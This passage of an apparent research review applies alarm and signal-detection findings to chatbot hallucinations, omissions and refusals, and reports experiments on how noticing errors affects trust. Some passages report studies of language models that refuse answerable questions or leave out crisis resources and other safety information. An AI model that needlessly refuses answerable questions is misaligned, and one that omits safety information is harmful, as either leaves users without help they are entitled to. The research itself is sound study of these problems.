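*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) states that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses, the reverse of what many papers on alarms assume. This is plausible in a pharmacy, where a false alarm causes a short delay but a patient may get the wrong pill after a miss.

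Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, made the same prediction for automated driving. They expected misses to reduce trust more than false alarms because a false alarm is a nuisance but a miss can cause a crash. They planned to have 80 people supervise a simulated car while searching a screen for a letter Q among Os. Drivers would gain a point for each Q and lose five for each activation of the emergency brake. Some would get false warnings of stopped vehicles, some would get no warning of real obstacles, some would experience both errors and some neither. The researchers also expected both errors to reduce trust more on straight roads than on curvy ones, since drivers would expect the car to cope with a straight road. This second prediction closely resembles the finding on easy tasks. The paper is a study plan without results, so it shows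 only that an argument based on consequences can predict a greater loss of trust from either error, depending on what each one leads to.

### The cry-wolf effect

A person who has heard many false alarms may respond slowly to a true one or ignore it. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* links it to a loss of trust. But people may also ignore an alarm because answering it isn't worth the trouble, and the effect depends heavily on how easily they can check whether the alarm is true.

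Schuler summarises four experiments in which Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) showed this using a simulated control room. When operators had no way to check an alarm, many ignored alarms that were mostly false. Most operators ended up either responding to nearly all alarms or ignoring nearly all of them, and they ignored nearly all only when at least half were false. When operators could check alarms, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

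Treating all alarms alike can be sensible. Suppose that 70% of alarms are true, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and the operator can't check. Someone who answers every alarm will be right 70% of the time. Some people instead answer alarms about as often as they are true, which is called *probability matching*. Someone who answers 70% of these alarms at random will be right only 58% of the time (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3). Ignoring most of the alarms from a very unreliable system may likewise be reasonable, even though it looks like a collapse of trust.

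The mining simulation by Zuniga and colleagues, where checking was easy and students answered nearly every alarm, fits this view. The researchers also wrote a computer model of the task that learned only from rewards and kept no explicit memory of the alarm's errors. It closely reproduced how often the students checked the cart after an alarm. The students could therefore have been acting from a simple habit of repeating what had been rewarded, without judging whether the alarm was trustworthy.

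### Two mine-detection experiments in which false alarms did not lower trust

The experiments so far mostly measured behaviour. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) also measured trust. Seventy adults, recruited at Dalhousie University in Canada, looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each person checked 100 images with the aid at a low false-alarm setting and 100 at a high one, in varying order, and filled in a trust questionnaire after each set. The predictive values below are calculated from the error counts.

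| Over 100 images, half with a mine | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 39 | 45 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Correct rejections | 44 | 38 |
| Positive predictive value | .87 | .79 |
| Negative predictive value | .80 | .88 |
| Images on which the aid was right | 83% | 83% |

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two settings. Knocton and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced trust among people who did not know the rate, but they found no such effect in their analysis. One reason for the lack of a significant difference may be that the settings were quite similar. Doubling the false alarms lowered the share of true alerts only from 87% to 79%, whereas the faulty aids in the gauge experiment had shares of 100% and 56%.

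Information about the false-alarm rate did affect trust. Half of the participants learned before each set whether the false-alarm setting was high or low and what rate to expect, and they gave higher trust ratings than the others (p = .04). The instructions made false alarms sound twice as common as they were. They gave the rates as 12% and 24% of trials, but these were percentages of the images without a mine, so only 6% and 12% of all trials had a false alarm. As in the camouflage study, advance warning seems to have made errors easier to forgive, although the informed participants could also have trusted the aid more because it gave fewer false alarms than they expected.

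Uninformed participants behaved differently under the two settings even though their trust ratings did not change. With the high false-alarm setting, they became more willing to report a mine themselves, apparently because they accepted some of the aid's errors. The cry-wolf effect would have made them less willing. Participants who knew the rate did not change their behavior significantly.

The experimenters gave feedback only during training, before the aid appeared. After that, a participant who saw a rectangle around a rock could not find out that it was a rock. Knocton and colleagues acknowledge that novices may easily mistake false alarms for hits and misses for correct rejections. If so, the participants' trust ratings could hardly have reflected errors they did not know about.

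In 2023, researchers at Dalhousie ran a similar experiment with a much larger difference between the aids. Fifty students judged 340 sonar images each. For one group, the aid gave false alarms on 25% of trials and misses on 5.6%, and for the other group these figures were reversed. Every student also received advice from a supposed human teammate, whose answers the researchers had programmed to be right 73% of the time. The students entered their first impression, saw both pieces of advice and then gave a final answer.

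Trust in the aid fell over the session, but no faster with false alarms than with misses. Students whose aid made few false alarms and many misses trusted their teammate more, and only they became more confident in themselves during the session. The researchers suggest that when the teammate or the student marked a spot the aid had missed, the success reflected well on that person but not especially badly on the aid. The result for trust in the teammate is borderline (p = .049), so it needs to be replicated.

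Similar settings cannot explain the lack of an effect on trust in the aid this time. The researchers offer two other possible explanations. They had told the students that the aid compared objects with a database of known mines, and the students may have excused its errors for that reason. The students also again received no feedback while using the aid, so they could judge it only by how often it disagreed with them, without knowing whether they or the aid had been wrong.

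### Road warnings that did not help

Song and Wolfe studied warnings in short clips of real dashcam footage. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers had to report as fast as possible whether a hazard was on the left or right of the road. Every clip contained a hazard, and three quick beeps accompanied 80% of the hazards. The beeps came up to half a second early or a tenth of a second late. Despite the missing warnings, drivers responded faster with beeps than without them, by about 0.4 seconds when the beeps came earliest, and still located over 90% of the hazards correctly.

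In the second experiment, half of the clips had no hazard, so the beeps could now be false alarms. Forty-eight new drivers first reported whether there was a hazard and then located it. For one group, 80 of 100 beeps were true, and for the other, 50 of 100 were. When a hazard was present, the beeps made neither group faster or more accurate. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were roughly 12 to 19 times more likely if the beeps had no effect than if they had one.

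This was reasonable for the drivers whose beeps were true half the time, because the beeps had no connection with what was on the road. The result for the other group is more surprising. Their system missed one hazard in five, as in the first experiment, but now it also gave 20 false alarms. Song and Wolfe point out that simulator studies in which drivers still benefited from imperfect warnings had eight or fewer false alarms in a session. They suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number before they stop using the warnings.

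However, the comparison has a serious weakness, because adding clips without hazards also changed the task. Drivers in the first experiment knew that a hazard was coming and only had to locate it, which took about 0.3 seconds when the beeps came as the hazard began. Drivers in the second had to decide whether there was a hazard, which took about 1.7 seconds. They were right on more than nine clips in ten, so a warning could do little to improve their accuracy. They also did not ignore the beeps completely. When a clip had no hazard, they reported this sooner if they had heard beeps. Song and Wolfe measured speed and accuracy but did not ask about trust, so the drivers may have trusted the warnings but not needed them.

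### How much depends on reliability alone

People do better with aids that make fewer errors, and any difference between false alarms and misses adds to this more basic effect. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies that compared people working with and without a diagnostic aid. According to Schuler, the aid's reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results. Aids that were right more than about 70% of the time tended to help, and people with less reliable aids tended to do worse than people with no aid.

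The 70% figure is an average and a poor guide to any single system. In the gauge experiment, both faulty aids were right 60% of the time, but only the one prone to false alarms made students worse at detecting failures than students without an aid. In the first mine experiment, the aid was right on 83% of images, yet participants did no better with it (81% and 82% correct) than they did alone after practice (84%). The kind of error, the difficulty of the task and the user's skill evidently explain some of the variation that reliability does not.

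Schuler also compared the two errors across 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. People's unchecked compliance rose by about 7 points for every ten-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, and their unchecked reliance rose by about 9 points for every ten-point rise in the share of silences that were correct. The two slopes did not differ significantly. People also checked more often when a system was less accurate, and they may have been more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, but only two or three studies provided data on checking.

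This finding and the gauge experiment's can both be true. Schuler's analysis shows that each type of error reduces its own matching response by about the same amount. The asymmetry in the gauge experiment was that false alarms *also* reduced reliance, and Schuler did not test for that spillover.

### Which explanation fits best

The evidence is weakest for the idea that false alarms do more harm simply because they are false alarms. The harm shrank when Rice and McCarley reworded the messages, and easy misses hurt trust as much as easy false alarms. Neither result would be expected if the error type itself caused the harm. Visual or auditory salience cannot be the main cause either, since false alarms still did more harm in two laboratories where the two errors were equally visible.

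The extra damage from false alarms may still depend on whether people learn about the errors. The gauge, baggage and digit experiments, which all found this damage, gave feedback after every trial. The two mine experiments gave none while the aid was in use and found no difference in trust. This comparison is not a proper test, however, because no experiment here compared the two errors both with and without feedback. The mine experiments also relied on trust ratings, which often diverge from behaviour.

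The perceived cost of errors best explains why false alarms also affect reliance. It explains why people are quick to doubt an all-clear and slow to doubt an alert, and why this imbalance faded when a cancer-screening task became a sorting task. However, the direct evidence is thin and comes mainly from that one experiment, which had small groups. The explanation is also hard to refute, because almost any result fits some assumption about which error people fear more.

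The apparent ease of a task is better at explaining how far trust falls after an error that the user has recognised. Madhavan and colleagues varied ease directly and found the same effect for misses and false alarms in two studies. Ease doesn't explain why false alarms would lower reliance in a task as awkward as reading the gauge, so it can add to the cost account but not replace it. But it can also apply to errors that involve neither an alarm nor a silence, as long as the user sees the machine fail at something the user could have done.

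## Where a hallucination fits among misses and false alarms

An alarm either sounds or doesn't, and the event it is meant to detect either happens or doesn't. Conversations with a chatbot don't divide as clearly into these categories, so applying the alarm findings to hallucinations requires deciding what counts as the event, what counts as the signal, and whether the detector is the model or the person reading its answer.

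### The Idaho proposal

In *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory propose using signal detection theory to compare users' trust in a language model with the model's trustworthiness. The researchers are concerned about high-risk workplaces such as nuclear power plants, where people might use an unreliable model or fail to use a reliable one. Because the proposal is a framework rather than an experiment, it provides no evidence on how hallucinations affect trust.

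In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a literature review from the same laboratory, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the system, from the user's trust in it. They describe plant operators who ask a chatbot about the state of the plant instead of collecting sensor readings by hand. If the chatbot gives a false answer, an operator who doesn't recognise it as false may draw the wrong conclusion, and one who does may trust the system less in future.

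Signal detection theory suits this comparison because it separates how well a detector tells two things apart from how readily it responds. But there is more than one way to apply it. The model could be the detector, with hallucinations as its false alarms and omissions as its misses. A hallucination could also be more like a miss, since nothing warns the user of the error. Or the user could be the detector, watching for the model's errors.

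### The model as the detector

People sometimes use language models for detection tasks. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski imagines using a model to read each day's news reports and flag a particular kind of rare event, such as an emerging crisis. The event occurs on one day in 1,000. The model flags the event 99% of the time when it is in the reports, and makes one up 1% of the time when it is not. Over 100,000 days, those rates give the following counts.

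| Over 100,000 days | Event in the reports | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags an event | 99 | 999 |
| Model flags nothing | 1 | 98,901 |

About ten of every eleven flags are false. The formula for the positive predictive value gives the same result:

PPV = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

This model is a far better detector than the kitchen smoke alarm, with a d′ of 4.65 against 2.56. But only 9% of its flags are true, about the same as the alarm's 8% at its low threshold, because the event is ten times rarer than a kitchen fire. Half of the flags would be true if the event occurred on one day in 100, and 92% would be if it occurred on one day in ten. An event occurs on only one in about 99,000 of the days the model doesn't flag. By Meyer's rule, the user should check every flag and ignore the days without one.

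Kucharski accepts that a person could check each flag against the report it came from. But for someone who tracks many rare events, the checking would soon use up the time the model was supposed to save.

Kucharski's 1% figure is a rough assumption, taken from a leaderboard on which the best models hallucinated in just under 1% of short summaries. Most invented details in a summary, such as a wrong date, would not be the event the user is looking for, so false flags might be rarer than in the example. But asking a model to look for one particular event might make it more likely to report one. The calculation illustrates the effect of rarity well, but it doesn't estimate the error rate of any real system.

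The comparison with alarms works here because the task is to answer a yes-or-no question, as it is when checking whether a contract contains a certain clause or whether a patient's record mentions an allergy. Each document is one case with one right answer, and "nothing found" is equivalent to an alarm staying silent.

### Why open-ended answers do not fit

Most questions to a chatbot don't fit easily into the categories of misses and false alarms. Someone who asks what caused a war, for example, gets several paragraphs in reply, and it is hard to say what the chatbot's silence would mean.

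One can think of the model as choosing between asserting an answer and refusing, for example by saying "I don't know". A hallucination is then a false alarm, because the model asserted something it should have withheld. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists too low a threshold for assertion among the possible causes of a wrong answer, along with lack of knowledge. Raising the threshold prevents some false answers but also withholds some true ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of Llama 3.1 that had the lowest hallucination rate in one test of factual questions but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. On this view, the counterpart of a miss is a needless refusal, and there is no category for an omission from an otherwise good answer.

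A refusal also differs from an alarm's silence, which a cook takes to mean that there is no fire. A user who gets a refusal from a chatbot notices at once that they have learned nothing about the question. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with prepared answers, half of them true and half hallucinated. For most participants, refusals replaced two or four of the answers. On a five-point scale, people were about 1.9 points less satisfied with refusals than with answers. They preferred even hallucinations to refusals, although they rated the hallucinations less accurate than the true answers. A brief explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when refusals were more frequent.

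Refusals did not significantly change people's overall rating of the system, which covered trust, competence and usefulness. People also did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate, and Nahar and colleagues infer that they did not see refusals as a sign of care. But half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so people had no good reason to see refusals that way. A model that refuses only when it is unsure should get more of its other answers right, but this experiment cannot show whether users would rate such a model more highly.

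Open-ended answers also have no fixed set of events. For the smoke alarm, each evening is one occasion on which it can be right or wrong. When a model writes twenty statements about a war, nobody can count the false statements it could have made but did not, which are its correct rejections. Without that count, there is no false-alarm rate and therefore no d′. One can still calculate the share of statements that are true, which resembles a positive predictive value. Given a list of the points the answer needed to cover, one can also calculate the share it covered, which resembles a hit rate.

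An answer can also contain nineteen true statements and one false one, which makes it neither a hit nor a false alarm as a whole. Liu and colleagues split answers into single claims, which makes scoring possible. But users often act on the whole answer, and one wrong dose can matter more than nineteen correct statements about a drug.

Kalai and colleagues do link hallucinations to yes-or-no decisions, though in a way that complicates the comparison with false alarms. They consider what would happen if one used a language model to sort statements into valid ones and errors, by accepting every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Valid statements make up half of the test and errors the other half. Leaving out some small correction terms, they prove that

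rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of possible errors, or 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date counts for half of the test, so the rate of sorting errors is one half. The model should therefore generate errors almost all the time, and it does, because a date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

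The sorter's only mistake was to reject the true date, which is a miss. The model still hallucinates because it has to name some date. Calling a hallucination a false alarm therefore describes what the user receives, but the mistake that caused it may be of another kind, such as a miss.

### Omissions as the counterpart of misses

An omission is most like a miss when the reader takes the lack of a warning to mean there is no danger. Someone who asks how to take a new medicine and gets an answer that doesn't mention alcohol may drink that evening. This is reliance in Meyer's sense. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same mistake among people who use AI to review nuclear safety. They fail to act because the system did not prompt them, and they take the lack of a prompt as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system could not have detected the problem.

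Omissions can be dangerous in mental health advice. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3, an open model that is now dated, answer 2,075 questions. Another model wrote the questions and built some of them around real posts from support forums. Three people marked each answer for hallucinations and omissions. They counted an omission if the answer lacked important clinical or safety information, such as crisis resources for someone who mentioned self-harm, even if the question had not asked for it.

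Hallucinations occurred in 6.5% of the answers and omissions in 13.2%. For the 163 questions about crisis and suicidality, 4.3% of the answers contained a hallucination, but 36.2% had an omission. Counting only hallucinations would have made these answers look safer than average.

The topics in Ni and colleagues' study don't show the simple trade-off between the two kinds of error that the settings of a single alarm do. Questions about medication had the highest hallucination rate (10.9%) and an average omission rate (13.2%), while questions about other illnesses alongside the mental health problem had few errors of either kind. Some topics may be harder for the model, which in signal detection terms would be a difference in sensitivity.

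Omissions are also harder to find than hallucinations. Reiter explains in *Dont ignore omissions!* that people can look for hallucinations by checking a text claim by claim. To look for omissions, they need a list of what the text should have contained, and writing that list takes someone who knows the subject and what matters to the reader. Reiter searched the papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission.

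The user of a chatbot rarely has such a list. The owner of a smoke alarm at least knows which event it should signal, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug may never have heard of the side effect that the answer left out. The patient also still receives the rest of the answer, so there is no silence to suggest that something is missing.

### Hallucinations that pass like misses

A hallucination can be more like a miss than a false alarm for the person who receives it. As when an alarm misses a fire, the machine gives the person no reason to check, and they learn of the error only from something else, such as the smell of smoke or a colleague who knows better.

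Despite this resemblance, the user is still acting on something the model asserted, so under Meyer's rule the decision should depend on the share of the model's assertions that are true. A hallucination also gives the user a specific claim to check, such as an invented book title, whereas an alarm that stays silent does not.

The resemblance also ends once the user recognises the error, because the hallucination is then more like a false alarm that the user has recognised as false, and it can be just as conspicuous. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Other models gave answers as high as 7. Anyone who can spell can recognise these answers as wrong. Since people lose trust in an aid that fails at something easy, one such answer might reduce trust in a model more than many wrong answers about obscure subjects.

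Yamani and colleagues' two outcomes for the plant operator therefore resemble different errors. The false answer works like a miss and endangers the plant until the operator recognizes that it is false. After that, it works like a false alarm and can reduce the operator's trust.

### The older meaning of "omission error"

Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms also use "omission", but for a mistake by the user. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of error that can result. People make an *omission error* when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make a *commission error* when they follow the aid's instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

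| The machine's error | The user's error, if the user does not catch it |
|---|---|
| An alarm misses an event | Overlooking the event (omission error) |
| An alarm gives a false alarm | Acting on it (commission error) |
| A language model leaves out something important | Going ahead without it (omission error) |
| A language model hallucinates | Accepting the false statement (commission error) |

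A machine's error does not always lead the user to make one. Skitka measured how often it does in a simulated flying task with 80 students. They steered with a joystick and also had to respond to 100 events on a map and four gauges. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always right.

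Students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it overlooked 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the others.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it, estimating that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Too high an opinion of the aid therefore does not explain these errors. A chatbot user who says that chatbots often make things up may accept a hallucination in the same way. The user is also in a worse position to notice the error than Skitka's students, who had accurate instruments on the same screen.

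According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. People can therefore keep accepting hallucinations even after they get used to chatbots.

### The user as the detector

The remaining option is to apply signal detection theory to the user, who tries to detect errors in the model's output and signals one by doubting the output. The user misses an error by accepting a fabrication and raises a false alarm by doubting a true answer.

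Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for using this approach when a person has to oversee an AI system. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect both people's sensitivity to errors and their response bias, which corresponds to an alarm's threshold. Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, which requires first choosing what counts as fair, much as judging hallucinations requires choosing a reference. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used the approach, in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. What people learned before the task and how the screen presented the information both affected how well they caught errors.

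In an invented example, two readers judge the same 100 claims from a chatbot, 10 of which are false. The readers have the same sensitivity, meaning they are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but they differ in bias because one is more suspicious.

| Of 100 claims, 10 of them false | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| False claims doubted (hits) | 4 | 6 |
| False claims accepted (misses) | 6 | 4 |
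| True claims doubted (false alarms) | 9 | about 20 |
| True claims accepted (correct rejections) | 81 | about 70 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The suspicious reader catches two more errors but also doubts roughly eleven more true claims. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might turn the trusting reader into the suspicious one without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. To raise d′, readers would need more knowledge of the subject or better evidence, such as a link to a source.

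The theory also gives a standard for how suspicious a reader should be. Let p be the share of claims that are false. Let L be how much more typical a claim's appearance is of false claims than of true ones. If a check always settles the matter, the reader should check a claim when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless check / cost of accepting a false claim)

Suppose a check takes a minute and accepting a false claim wastes an hour. If 10% of claims are false, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/60, or 0.15. The reader should then check every claim unless its appearance is at least seven times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If only 1% are false, the figure is 1.65, and the reader should check a claim only if its appearance is at least 1.65 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. This makes the comparison between trust and trustworthiness precise. The model's trustworthiness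 determines p, the reader's threshold reflects their trust, and the formula gives the threshold appropriate for that p.

Of the three comparisons, this one fits open-ended answers best, because it doesn't require cases where the model gives no response and works with any set of claims the reader has seen. But readers seldom judge an answer claim by claim, and many will accept most of it by default. A reader's sensitivity can also change, since looking something up makes it much easier to tell true from false. And an omission gives the reader no claim to doubt, unless one counts the implied claim that the answer is complete.

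### What each comparison predicts about trust

If the model is the detector, hallucinations should make people slower to accept what it asserts, and omissions should make them look elsewhere for what it might have left out. The gauge experiment suggests that hallucinations may have both effects, because someone who catches a model inventing things may also stop assuming that its answers are complete. A model like the one in Kucharski's example, where ten of every eleven flags are false, should produce a cry-wolf effect, especially if the flags are hard to check. These predictions assume that users find out about the errors.

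If a hallucination works like an unnoticed miss, it should not reduce trust until someone discovers it. Trust might even rise before then, because a user who believes a false answer sees it as another success. The number of hallucinations would then poorly predict how much people trust a model, and the time it takes to discover them would strongly affect that trust.

If the user is the detector, trust should depend on the errors that users *think* they have found. The trusting reader in the example doubts 13 of the 100 claims, but only 4 of those 13 are false, and the reader accepts 6 other false claims. The reader's trust rating might still look well matched to the model, because 13 is close to the true total of 10 errors. Two people could also read the same answers and trust the model to different degrees because only one of them noticed a false statement. Researchers can test this prediction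 by giving everyone the same faulty answer, asking whether they saw anything wrong with it, and comparing the trust ratings of those who did and those who did not.

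## The reasoning-chain experiment: trust fell when readers noticed the error

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came close to running this test. They showed 800 people a moral judgment by an AI system together with the reasoning behind it, and planted an error in three quarters of the arguments. Each person said whether the reasoning contained an error and then rated their trust. A later revision of the paper, first released in November 2025, found that readers who reported an error rated their trust more than a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than readers who didn't.

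### One scenario, one argument and three questions

Each participant saw a picture, a short description of an everyday situation, the AI's step-by-step reasoning (its *reasoning chain*) and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The scenarios came from MORALISE, a collection that labels each situation with the verdict most people give. Park and colleagues recruited the participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

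GPT-4 wrote two sound chains for each of 400 scenarios, one arguing for the majority verdict and one for the opposite. The researchers read all 800 and replaced any that had a flaw. These were the *clean* chains. To plant an error, they changed a sentence that the verdict depended on:

- For an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed over the join.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote it so that it conflicted with an earlier step.
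- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

An omission in this experiment is a gap in an argument. This is narrower than the omissions most like an alarm's misses, such as a drug interaction left out of an answer.

About 100 people saw each combination of verdict and reasoning. GPT-4 also reworded the chains in three tones without changing their content. The hedged version used words like "might" and "perhaps", the neutral version "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version "definitely" and "it is evident that".

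Participants always answered the questions in the same order, starting with a yes or no on whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict, and finally whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review. In an appendix, Park and colleagues describe the last question as one about trust in the response overall, which is a milder question. Nobody told the participants which verdicts or reasoning chains were sound. Each person saw only one scenario, so they rated their trust without having seen the system succeed or fail before.

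### Readers caught fabrications more often than gaps

| Verdict | Reasoning | Readers who flagged an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Majority | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Majority | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Majority | Hallucination | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Opposite | Clean | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Opposite | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
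| Opposite | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Opposite | Hallucination | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

Trust was lowest for the two kinds of error that readers flagged most often. When the two verdicts are combined, 66% of readers flagged an error in a chain with a hallucination, about 68% in one with a contradiction and 39% in one with an omission. Trust averaged 2.22 for hallucinations, about 2.3 for contradictions and 2.86 for omissions, compared with 3.23 for clean chains. Agreement followed the same pattern, at about 3.4, 3.5 and 4.0, compared with 4.2 for clean chains.

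When a step is missing, readers have no sentence to object to. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, so they filled it in themselves and saw nothing wrong. Omissions were also the hardest errors to detect for the six AI models that Park and colleagues gave the same task, yet they were the most common error in the chains those models wrote.

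Readers also flagged an error in 15.5% of the clean chains, which is their false-alarm rate in signal detection terms. Some of the 39% who flagged an omission had therefore probably not noticed it. If 15.5% of readers would have flagged any chain, whatever it contained, the share who flagged an omission because of the omission is (0.39 − 0.155) / (1 − 0.155), or about 28%. The same correction lowers the figure for hallucinations from 66% to about 60%. This crude correction widens the difference between the two errors. Sensitivity was also higher for hallucinations, with a d′ of about 1.4, compared with 0.7 for omissions.

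A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show what the reader objected to. Someone who flagged a chain with a hallucination may have missed the invented detail and disliked a different step, so a flag is only a rough measure of whether the reader noticed the error.

The verdict affected trust even more than the errors did. Among clean chains, trust was 4.45 for those that reached the majority verdict and 1.97 for those that reached the opposite one. Chains that contained a hallucination but reached the majority verdict were rated 3.02, still higher than clean chains with the opposite verdict. Across all participants, trust correlated at .82 with agreement with the verdict and at −.45 with flagging an error. Park and colleagues conclude that trust ratings mainly reflected whether people agreed with the verdict.

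### Trust among readers who flagged an error and readers who missed it

Park and colleagues then took the flawed chains alone and divided the readers by whether they had flagged an error.

| | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain, reader flagged an error | 3.30 | 1.99 |
| Flawed chain, reader flagged nothing | 4.08 | 3.12 |
| Clean chain, all readers | 4.21 | 3.23 |

Readers who flagged nothing trusted the system about as much as readers of clean chains did, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Readers who flagged an error trusted it 1.13 points less than those who did not. These results are consistent with the idea that a hallucination affects trust like an unnoticed miss until the reader recognises it, and like a recognised false alarm afterwards.

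The comparison with clean chains slightly understates the difference in trust, though, because the clean-chain average of 3.23 includes the 15.5% of readers who thought they had found an error. If those people gave a rating of about 1.99, like other readers who flagged something, the remaining readers of clean chains averaged about 3.46. That group is the fair comparison for readers who missed an error, whose trust would then be about a third of a point lower. An error that a reader doesn't report may still reduce trust slightly, perhaps by making the argument feel less convincing.

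How much of the difference between hallucinations and omissions comes from how often readers noticed them? A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a rough idea. Suppose that everyone who flagged an error gave a trust rating of 1.99 and everyone else gave 3.12, whatever the error was. The average for hallucinations should then be

0.66 × 1.99 + 0.34 × 3.12 ≈ 2.37

and the average for omissions should be

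0.39 × 1.99 + 0.61 × 3.12 ≈ 2.68

| | Share who flagged an error | Trust predicted from that share | Trust observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | about 68% | 2.35 | about 2.3 |
| Hallucination | 66% | 2.37 | 2.22 |
| Omission | 39% | 2.68 | 2.86 |

The predicted gap between hallucinations and omissions is 0.31 points and the observed gap is 0.64, so the difference in detection accounts for about half of it. The other half must have another cause. Readers may think worse of a system that invents things than of one that skips a step, even when they notice both. The calculation can't show whether this is the reason, because Park and colleagues give the split only for all three errors combined. The predictions must also be right on average, because 1.99 and 3.12 come from the same trials, so only the differences between the errors are informative.

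They also counted the readers who missed an error but still gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. These readers made up 27.5% of those shown an omission, 14.5% of those shown a contradiction and 13.0% of those shown a hallucination. As a share of only the readers who missed each type of error, that works out to about 45%, 46% and 38%. Readers who missed an omission were therefore no more likely to give a high rating than those who missed a contradiction, and only somewhat more likely than those who missed a hallucination. This suggests that omissions produced more misplaced confidence mainly because more people missed them. The exact rates are uncertain, because an appendix to the paper uses what appears to be the same definition but gives the figure for omissions as 42% with the majority verdict and 35% with the opposite one.

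### A confident tone made readers flag fewer errors

The experiment also tested whether a confident tone in itself makes errors harder to notice. Its evidence on this question is stronger, because Park and colleagues chose the tone rather than leaving it to the reader. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Tone | Readers who flagged an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% (44.0–56.8) | 2.56 (2.38–2.75) |
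| Neutral | 47.0% (40.9–53.2) | 2.70 (2.52–2.88) |
| Confident | 40.5% (34.6–46.7) | 2.70 (2.53–2.89) |

Readers were less likely to flag an error when the tone was confident than when it was neutral. In a regression that adjusted for scenario difficulty, the odds of flagging were about 39% lower with a confident tone, a significant difference. The raw percentages imply odds about 23% lower. Tone had no significant effect on trust or agreement.

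Park and colleagues describe these percentages as averages over the three kinds of error, but they must also include the clean chains. Readers flagged about 58% of the flawed chains, which is higher than the percentage for any tone, so the clean chains must have lowered the averages. Part of the fall could therefore be a fall in false alarms. A confident tone might raise readers' threshold for calling anything an error without changing their sensitivity. But Park and colleagues also report that the effect was strongest for omissions, so readers probably missed some real errors too.

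A confident tone reduced flagging but didn't raise trust, even though flagging an error went with a loss of 1.13 points of trust. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that scrutiny and trust can change independently, but the expected rise in trust may simply have been too small to detect. Going from a neutral to a confident tone lowered flagging by 6.5 percentage points, so at 1.13 points of trust per flag, average trust should have risen by only about 0.07. The confidence intervals for trust extend almost 0.2 on either side, and their width suggests that an experiment would need roughly 20,000 participants to detect so small a change reliably. The result is therefore compatible with noticing an error having a large effect on trust or none at all.

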